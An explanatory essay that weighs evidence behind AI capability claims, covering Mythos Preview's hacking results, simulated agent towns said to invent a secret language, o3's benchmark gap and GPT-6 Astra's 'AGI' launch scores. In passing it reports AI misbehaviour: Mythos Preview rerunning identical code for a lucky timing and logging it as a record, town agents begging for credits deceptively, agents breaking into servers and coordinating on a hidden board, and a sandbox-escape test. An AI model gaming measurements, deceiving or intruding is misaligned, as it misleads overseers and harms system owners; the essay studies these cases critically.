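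A comment on the sandbox article quotes a later statement by Anthropic that it "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5 on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but remained well behind at exploiting them. This supports Anthropic's explanation for the skill at finding flaws, which seems to come from general ability. The gap in exploiting them could mean that the Mythos models had some training that Opus 5 lacked. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the models may differ in other ways and Mythos 5 is not Mythos Preview.

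Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing how many of its reinforcement learning tasks involved security and what those tasks rewarded. Test scores from before and after that training would also help, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The best evidence would be a second model trained the same way but without the security tasks, though training one this large would be very expensive. If the details are too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer could inspect them in confidence. Anthropic has already given external reviewers private details of the research behind the model's general gains.

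### Breakthroughs that shrank on inspection

In the early weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases that looked like independent discovery, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

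These claims concerned AI research, not hacking, but checking either kind requires reconstructing who chose the problem, who suggested the method and how many attempts came before the one that worked. In another example from the system card, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a piece of software and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky timing. It recorded one such result as a new best.

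Anthropic says it investigated only claims in the model's favour, so its findings can't show how often people underestimated the model. Its account of the early stories is more believable because it had a commercial reason to leave them uncorrected.

### Verdicts on finding and exploiting

| Part of the claim | Exploiting flaws | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Holds well | Holds well |
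| Novelty | Holds well against the models of April 2026 | Weak, because older and cheaper models also find serious flaws |
| Suddenness | Holds in part, at about seven months ahead of trend | Not shown |
| Untrained origin | Not shown | Plausible but not shown |
| Generality | Holds in part | Holds in part |

The claim only partly passes the test for suddenness because Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on Firefox and the earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. If scores were available for more versions between Opus 4.6 and the April model, the rise might look steep but continuous. Anthropic has those intermediate versions and could publish their scores.

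There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview's hacking skill generalises across types of software. Besides browsers and operating systems, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency), all of which became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, with eight tries at each. But an outside tester found that an early version could not break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software by any new route. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* predicts that the model will be weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and other specialised software that is rare in training data. None of the published tests covers enough of that software to check this prediction.

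## AI agents said to have invented their own language

On 15 September 2026, the New York company Emergence released a report on simulated towns in which AI agents had interacted for 16 days. An agent is a language model that acts by itself over many steps, using software tools. The agents had adopted their own phrases, and the company's researchers could no longer follow many of their messages. By the next day, there were headlines about secret codes and a secret language.

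The headlines combined three claims. There is good evidence that the agents developed a shorthand, incomplete evidence that outsiders couldn't read it, and no evidence that the agents meant to keep outsiders from reading it. News reports also compared the models with one another, and the reliability of that comparison depends on how many times Emergence ran each town.

### Ten agents to a town

Emergence has run the experiment in two seasons. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and the first season, in which five towns ran for 15 days with the same ten agents in each. In four towns, a single model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mixture of the four models.

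Each town has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and receives New York's weather and real news. An agent's prompt gives it a role, such as scientist, risk researcher or conflict mediator. The agent has more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting and committing crimes, some of which work only in certain places. It keeps a record of events, writes diaries that it later rereads, and labels other agents as friends or rivals. It dies if its energy runs out. The prompts forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents can pass new laws with 70% of the vote.

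Emergence can also stage disruptions, such as a phishing attack, a rogue agent or a sudden shortage. Akkil and colleagues present these as a feature of the platform, not as part of their five-town comparison.

The language claim comes from the second season. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that this season had eight towns of ten agents each, and that seven of the towns used a single model while the eighth used a mixture. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the towns made more than 850,000 calls to the models. Emergence had added a central bank, an attention market and a reputation system.

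### What "unintelligible" meant

The share of messages that the researchers couldn't understand rose steeply in some towns within days. The figures Fernández de Lis gives seem to be peaks rather than averages.

| Model running the town | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Almost 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
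| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Grok 4.3 | No figure, as the town collapsed on the fourth day |
| Mixture | No figure in the news reports |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing who the readers were and what they saw. Fernández de Lis attributes the judgement to "researchers" and SmarterArticles to human reviewers. Neither source reports how many people read each message, whether they agreed, or how much of the earlier conversation they had seen, and neither mentions a comparison text. An outsider who opened the work chat of a hospital ward or a software team after two weeks would also be lost at times. If such a reader couldn't follow 40% of those messages, the Claude town's figure would be ordinary.

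Context can make these phrases much easier to understand. Fernández de Lis lists "True Kintsugi" among the phrases the researchers could not interpret. Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with gold, and a longer quotation reads "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry". In a town where agents steal from and deceive one another, this plausibly means that repairing a relationship starts with owning up. SmarterArticles provides context for a Claude agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold" reader was one with no stake in the outcome, so the remark meant that the paper had been through three independent reviews and improved.

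Other messages may have had no meaning. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups settle on words, sorts the difficult messages into those that were compressed, those that relied on shared metaphors, and those that used technical jargon with no clear referent. Such jargon isn't a language, since the other agents couldn't have understood it either. In the first season, Akkil and colleagues had already described the Gemini town as a "shared hallucination", in which agents built elaborate stories with no basis in the state of their world.

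To tell shorthand from nonsense, researchers could ask several agents separately what a phrase means and check whether their answers match. They could also check whether an agent that receives an opaque message does what the sender requested.

The first season also shows why such judgements need checking. The researchers used a language model to search the logged actions for deception, then compared its findings with the records of credits and votes. They could confirm 21 of the 52 cases it flagged outside the Claude town. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of thefts that the model had misclassified as made up. Unintelligibility is harder to check because no such record exists, so agreement between independent readers matters more.

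### How "the ledger remembers" spread

The best-known phrase, "The ledger remembers," came from an agent running on a Mistral model, according to SmarterArticles. The agent wrote it after finishing a piece of work, to warn its colleagues that the town kept a record of their actions and would consult it. Another agent passed it on, and before long, Baronchelli writes, agents were using such expressions without explanation. Fernández de Lis counts nearly 5,000 uses by the end, and SmarterArticles counts more than 5,000.

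If all of these came from one town, each agent used the phrase about 31 times a day. The season's 850,000 model calls average roughly 660 per agent per day, so that would be one use about every 20 calls. That is frequent enough to call a habit, but the total doesn't show how many agents had it. One agent could have produced much of the count by copying the phrase from its own diary. Better evidence would be the number of agents that used the phrase and whether each had read it before first writing it.

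Ten agents that run on the same model also share the same tendencies. If the model is inclined to write "the ledger remembers" when discussing records, several agents could arrive at the phrase separately, and it would look as though it had spread. The mixed town, where agents ran on different models, provides some evidence against this explanation. "Cold read", meaning an independent check that settles a dispute, caught on there and reached 1,472 uses. Sharing a model may still have helped phrases catch on elsewhere. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, a commentary on a news article of the same name, notes that agents adopted less slang when different models took part.

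"The ledger remembers" is also easy to understand. If it came from the Mistral town, researchers could follow more than 95% of the messages there. The most quoted example is therefore good evidence that agents formed a shorthand, but not that people couldn't read it. The quoted phrases are a selection, like the clips that companies publish of their video models, and people chose them because they were memorable.

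### Why one run per model is too few

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated network but, as Baronchelli points out, Emergence ran each town of the second season only once. One clear example is enough to show that a shorthand can form, but eight towns are too few to show that Gemini is more prone to obscure language than Mistral.

A town of ten agents gives one independent result, not ten, because the agents read and imitate one another. If a respected agent happens to write in riddles on the second day, the others may copy it, but another run of the same model might produce a town where everyone writes plainly. The error bar on a single town's percentage is tiny because the town produces so many messages, but it doesn't include the variation between runs.

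Of the six one-model towns with a figure, three had a share above 40% and three had 20% or less. If every town had an even chance of turning obscure, whatever its model, the most likely split would be three and three, which would happen about 31% of the time. So the table might look like this even if the models had no differing tendencies.

A few repeated runs of each model would settle whether the model affects how obscure the language is. If it made no difference, a single Gemini run would still be more obscure than a single Mistral run half the time. With three runs each, all of Gemini's would be more obscure than all of Mistral's by chance only 1 time in 20, and with five runs each, 1 time in 252.

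Emergence ran the second season only once, probably because of cost, since the eight towns used close to 50 billion tokens. In the first season, Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and published one representative run for each town. They found that the broad outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. This is some evidence that models have tendencies of their own, as is the fact that the Grok towns died out within about four days in both seasons, with different versions of the model. But a percentage of unreadable messages is the sort of number that varied between runs.

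### What the towns may have suggested to the agents

According to Baronchelli, nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Their surroundings could still have shaped what they invented. The agents had reputations to lose and lived in a town that records credits and debts, so they had good reason to talk about ledgers. SmarterArticles similarly argues that the reputation system gave them more occasion to develop a vocabulary of trust.

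The roles could have had a similar effect. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant that a signal was confirmed to be absent and that its absence counted as evidence. In the Claude town, "name-first" meant putting one's name to a claim. These resemble the habits of a research laboratory, and the first season's roles included scientist, risk researcher and behaviour analyst. If the second season kept those roles, the agents were partly playing the characters their prompts described.

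Memory could also make an agent's writing steadily denser, even if the agent never spoke to anyone. A language model continues the text it is given, and an agent that reads its own diary every day is repeatedly given its own phrasing. The agents also wrote for other agents, so they had little reason to keep their writing readable for people.

An early experiment with much simpler agents shows how much the setting can determine the words that agents invent. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes agents that invented terms such as "top-most" and "left-most" for landmarks. These terms depended on all the agents sharing one set of map coordinates. When the researchers gave each agent its own point of view instead, the direction words disappeared and the agents referred to landmarks by colour.

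Emergence could learn as much by changing one feature of its towns at a time, with several runs for each version.

| Control run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The same model and town, started again | How much the results vary by chance |
| One agent alone, with its diaries | Whether obscure writing needs a group |
| No bank or reputation system | Whether the economy supplied the talk of ledgers and trust |
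| Everyday roles, such as baker or bus driver | Whether the research jargon came from the roles |
| A person who must act on the messages | Whether agents stay clear when a reader needs them to |

According to SmarterArticles, Emergence has published the agents' profiles, the town's constitution and the configuration files for both seasons, so anyone can search them for "ledger", "cold" or "null". A match would not prove that the agents took the word from there, but it would make the claim that "nobody taught them" harder to defend. As of late September 2026, Emergence had yet to release the full transcripts, so nobody outside Emergence could repeat the language analysis.

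Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, an open-source platform for controlled, repeatable experiments on how agents' language changes. In one scenario, a stranger has to describe a sick alien's symptoms to a distant doctor, and the alien gets worse the longer they take. Experimenters can rerun the scenario with different time pressure and tools to test whether haste leads agents to use shorthand. Emergence's towns are more like real deployments, but so much happens in them at once that it is hard to tell what caused any one phrase.

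### Shared words without a leader

Other research strongly supports the claim that agents can form a shorthand without instructions. Baronchelli's work on it goes back to a 2006 model called the naming game, in which simple programs meet in pairs and one offers a name for an object. In the standard version, if the second program already has that name on its list, both delete all their other names for the object. Otherwise, the second program adds the name to its list. No program has information about the whole group, yet they all end up using the same name. The final move to agreement is sharper in larger populations.

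In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola tried a similar game with people. Two players at a time were shown the same face, and each gave it a name. They earned a reward if their names matched. Players could see their partner's choice but not the choices of the group as a whole. The group settled on a single name when any two players could be paired, but different names could survive in different parts of the network when players were paired only with certain others.

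The 2025 experiments replaced the people with language models. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a press release from City St George's university, describes how groups of agents agreed on conventions much as human communities do. The result held with four different models. Some groups also came to prefer one name, even though their agents did not have that preference individually. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this, which is a good reason to test groups, as Emergence does.

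These experiments gave agents a task built around agreement. The towns had no such task, so their results extend the finding to looser conditions, though agents there could still benefit from being understood. Baronchelli adds that Emergence's results don't show the sharp transition of his 2006 model. He isn't a neutral judge of the subject's importance, but he argued against a dramatic reading of the report even though he had good reason to welcome one.

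In December, a larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), traced new names through more than 2.5 million messages in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. An agent was more likely to adopt a name it had encountered often, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. In the towns and on the social network, short names did better than long ones.

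This makes the phrases in the newspapers seem to be the few that survived out of a great many attempts. In follow-up experiments, separate populations also settled on different names for the same kind of object. That is the strongest reason to expect that a second run of Emergence's towns would produce different phrases, even if it again produced a shorthand.

Whether this ability was untaught depends on what "untaught" means, as with Google's Bengali claim. Nobody taught the agents to coin words, but the models behind them learned from human writing, which is full of slang, jargon and explanations of both.

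### Two earlier stories about AI languages

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained programs to bargain with each other over a set of items. The training rewarded good deals but not proper English, so the messages drifted into repetitive strings that still worked for bargaining. The researchers wanted readable output, so they changed the training. News reports misreported this as Facebook shutting down an AI in alarm because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, spent considerable effort correcting the story, according to SmarterArticles.

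The technical cause was different from the one in Emergence's towns. Facebook's training altered the programs themselves, whereas Emergence used finished commercial models, and text built up in the agents' memories over the 16 days. The shorthand should therefore disappear if someone erases those memories, and an agent new to the town should start using it if it receives them. Both predictions would be easy to test.

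On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, it was hard to tell who was writing. Screenshots of posts in which agents proposed a private language spread widely, but the agents' human owners could tell them what to post, and people could also post while posing as agents. Observers disagreed about how much of the conversation was the agents' own. The same doubt applies to any open network, and Baronchelli's December study counts "agents or accounts" rather than agents alone. Emergence's towns are better evidence here because the company chose the agents and logged everything they did.

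### From shorthand to secret language

The claim that the agents meant to hide appeared mostly in headlines. Fernández de Lis's article describes communication that became "increasingly closed off" to human observers, while its headline adds a motive, "to shut humans out". The headline on her Spanish version for Argentina's *La Nación*, *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (2026), gives the same motive. Both summaries also misstate the number of models, which was seven. The English one gives eight, which is the number of towns, and the Spanish one gives ten, which is the number of agents in each town.

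Other outlets put a bold headline above a cautious summary that was closer to the evidence. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) has a subheading about "new terms and communication conventions". Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes the "secret language" as "shorthand and new word meanings" in its page description.

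Similarly, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), which covered the first season, called Claude "the safest" in its headline, but Akkil and colleagues explicitly make no statistical claim about how the models rank. Their Claude town had no recorded thefts, assaults or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits when it still had some, according to the records.

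Emergence also has a commercial interest in how people read its results. It builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, according to Tech Monitor, and concluded from the first season that agents need stronger guardrails based on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules). It also works to keep such agents within bounds, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026), the article Downes comments on. A report that agents drift beyond human understanding makes that work look more necessary. That interest is a reason to want the transcripts and an outside analysis, but it doesn't make the findings false, and the company has published more of its set-up than many developers do.

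Baronchelli says nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Agents can deceive, as the first season's beggars did, so it is reasonable to look for concealment. Schmidt Sciences describes a more worrying case, in which OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers shared their methods on a hidden message board and developed shorthand there. The shorthand helped them coordinate, but nothing in the description suggests that they designed it to confuse people.

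Emergence logs the agents' private diaries and messages, so its researchers can search both for any plan to avoid human readers. An experiment would be more convincing. The researchers could use prompts to tell agents in half of the towns that people read every message, and agents in the other half that nobody does. If agents use shorthand only to save effort, those who expect human readers should write at least as clearly as the others, but if they use it to hide, their messages should be harder to read.

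## OpenAI's o3 as announced, as released and as reported

OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 on 20 December 2024, reporting record scores on two difficult tests, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. It released a model of that name on 16 April 2025, and within a week outside testers had published much lower scores on both tests. The released model was a different one that used less computation per answer, and one of the tests had also changed, so the gap doesn't show that the December scores were false.

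### A record on ARC-AGI

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Most people find the tasks easy, but language models had done badly on them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

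ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 private tasks, with two amounts of computation that OpenAI chose.

| Setting | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Estimated cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

At the high setting, o3 produced roughly 43 million words for each small puzzle. It used 172 times as much computation as at the lower setting and scored 12 points higher. Only the lower-setting result was within the cost limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

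The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize has estimated them from the prices of other models, and has revised them as new prices came out. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the test's successor, puts the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 a task. Token counts are better for comparison because they don't depend on prices. ARC Prize has since argued that companies should always report cost alongside accuracy, because they can raise accuracy by using more computation.

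ARC Prize called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. To show how sudden the change was, it noted that OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. This comparison leaves out o1, the reasoning model released between GPT-4o and o3. ARC Prize acknowledged in the same announcement that o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o, so the rise was steep but did not happen in a single jump. High scores were also not entirely new, since a combination of many programs from ARC Prize's public contest, each using little computing power, could reach 81% on another private set of tasks.

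OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. This was legitimate, because those tasks are meant for training and the 100 test tasks were different. But it weakens the claim that o3 was adapting to something unfamiliar, since it had been trained on puzzles of the same kind. ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without this training, so its result doesn't show how much the training helped.

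### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2% of them, when the best earlier score was 2%. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate courses or olympiads, so a model could score about 25% without solving any research-level problems.

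Even experts read a lot into o3's FrontierMath score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After the smaller o3-mini came out and scored 20%, the essay's author thought both of them had overreacted.

The public learned only on the day of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the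 problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Having the answers is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them, and OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to. But a company can benefit from seeing test questions without training on them. For example, it could try several prompts, tools or saved versions of a model and report the combination that does best on those questions. OpenAI also ran the December test itself, without Epoch AI.

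The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model did much worse on them than on the rest, that would suggest access had helped. The check can detect only a large effect, because the score of a model with a true success rate of 25% would typically vary by about six percentage points on 50 problems by chance.

### The model that people could use

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a retest on the same private set six days after the release. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, it scored under 3% at both settings. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it.

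| Test | Announced in December 2024 | Released in April 2025 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% | Model, computation, practice on ARC tasks |
| FrontierMath | 25% | About 10% | Model, probably computation and scaffold, set of questions |

The gap on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be due to chance. A score on 100 tasks typically varies by four or five points, and the smallest gap in the table is 23 points.

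On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 at its high setting returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out, and 82% of those answers were correct. Comparing that score with the 75.7% from December would be misleading, because o3 finished the easier tasks first and the 37 were not a fair sample. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept the high-setting result off its leaderboard and warned readers not to use it.

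OpenAI told ARC Prize in reply that the public o3 was a different model from the December one, that it had less computation available, and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the public model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview". The reply is credible, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that o3 kept performing better when it had longer to think. The reply also means that the December scores came from a system nobody could buy, which was easy to miss because both models had the same name.

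Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the FrontierMath gap, apart from the change of model. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, used more computation, or tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The different problem set probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is about 29. If the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one, the released model failed on problems that the preview had solved, which adding harder problems can't explain.

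A difference in computation is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold to a million tokens per problem in November 2025, so its limit in April was probably about 100,000. OpenAI's December chart also had a lower bar at about 7%, and OpenAI didn't explain how the two bars differed. If the lower bar was for a single attempt with ordinary settings, Epoch AI's 10% was close to what OpenAI had measured.

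### How quickly later models passed o3

Other OpenAI models have beaten both the December and the April scores. Crouse reports that o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released on the same day as o3, scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's test. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 had scored less than 3%. Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a later set of problems harder than those o3 attempted.

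The FrontierMath figures come from different editions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors, and an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A perfect score on the old edition was therefore probably impossible. The errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the two o3 scores, since both tests used uncorrected problems.

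### What companies leave out of their reports

Outsiders could explain most of the o3 gap because they could test the released model and because ARC Prize had published the number of samples and tokens. When few people can use a model, as with Claude Mythos Preview, readers depend much more on the developer's own report.

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the sections on dangerous abilities in such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system, and companies use the sections to argue that a model is safe to release. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. Models often did well on the tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why those results were still reassuring. He also argued that the companies' testing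 did not bring out their models' full abilities, and that they gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

Extra computation, good tools and many attempts help a company show a new ability in a launch announcement, but a weak test helps it show in a safety report that a dangerous ability is absent. Readers of either document need to know how hard the tester tried to draw out the ability. Stein-Perlman's conclusion is one critic's judgement of a small set of documents, not a scored survey, but anyone can check it against the published reports.

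STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what such a report should contain. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The standard asks developers to explain:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how they built and scored it
- which version of the model they tested, and with what tools and effort
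- how the model performed, and how people or other models performed on the same test
- how the results affected their decisions

It comes with a three-page template, so length is no excuse for leaving these things out. Most of the items would be just as useful in a launch announcement. Readers had the number of samples and tokens and a human comparison for o3's ARC-AGI score, but only a chart with two unexplained bars for its FrontierMath score.

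The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they reveal, including their training data, computation, testing and the effects of their models. In the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed the least about training data, training computation and how people use their models.

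Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages, like o3's two FrontierMath scores, can't be compared directly. Companies also earn points for publishing information, not for the quality of the tests behind it, so a company could score well and still make a claim that its evidence doesn't support.

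### Proof of performance in US advertising law

These standards are voluntary, but US advertising law is binding. Before a company makes an objective claim about how well its product works, it must have a reasonable basis for it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as test results, the company must have at least that much proof.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, applied it to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general writing. Random guessing would score about 50% if half of the test texts came from AI. The FTC also said that the developers had trained the underlying model to work well only on academic writing, although Workado marketed it for much wider use. The final order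 bars Workado from advertising how effective its detection tools are without competent and reliable evidence.

Workado's main fault was claiming generality without evidence for it. By the same rule, a company that sold one model by citing another model's score would need evidence that the score also held for the version customers received.

The law usually doesn't require advertisers to prove a boast that nobody could measure, such as "the best coffee in the world". Some of the largest claims about AI are closer to such boasts than to Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

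### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

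The fuller quotation in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is more tentative. Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model." His statement is partly a forecast of what people will later think, and no test from 2026 can settle that part.

Whether the evidence supports him also depends on how AGI is defined, because different definitions call for different tests. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

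OpenAI's launch page gives Astra's scores on dozens of tests. It most emphasizes three near-perfect scores: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It also includes proofs of two new results about prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. These proofs are better evidence of mathematical ability than the FrontierMath score, because nobody had the answers beforehand, while OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

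The same page shows more modest results on tests of longer practical work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, ahead of every other model listed but far from the maximum. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch evidence leaves out one of OpenAI's own tests of economic work. The omission is significant because OpenAI's definition of AGI rests on economically valuable work.

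### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions. A player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things, and scores higher for using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the standard scaffold that ARC Prize uses for every model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

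The standard scaffold discards the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving only its visible notes and a record of earlier moves. When that record grows too long, the scaffold drops the oldest part. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that both practices made its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look worse than it was. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise a long history instead of cutting it off.

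| Model | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private games | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's argument is reasonable. If customers will use a model that keeps its reasoning, a test that erases the reasoning underestimates the performance they will get. Any developer can use the features, and OpenAI says it did not design the changes for this test. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

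OpenAI's launch table unfairly compares Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by Sol, the older model, because Astra had the memory features and Sol didn't. A footnote explains Astra's set-up but doesn't mention the mismatch. OpenAI knew that the difference mattered, because it had shown five weeks earlier that the same features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

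With OpenAI's features, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. This supports a claim that Astra learns small, self-contained games at least as efficiently as a typical person. But other models may also be able to do better than their standard scores. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level with a scaffold that Nvidia built.

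### Scores that moved after publication

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models' scores rose on a health test.

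OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. The small size of the test supports part of this reply. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. On the other 41, Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers. Fable 5.1's scores of 87.8% and 78% are 36 and 32, so the change of nearly ten points is four problems. Two equally good models would differ by at least as much as Astra's 40 and Fable 5.1's 36 about one time in five.

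The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the two figures match its results for "max" and "high" respectively. OpenAI says on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it seems to have replaced one correct figure with the highest of six. The difference is trivial here, but on a noisier test, choosing the best of six runs could add several points.

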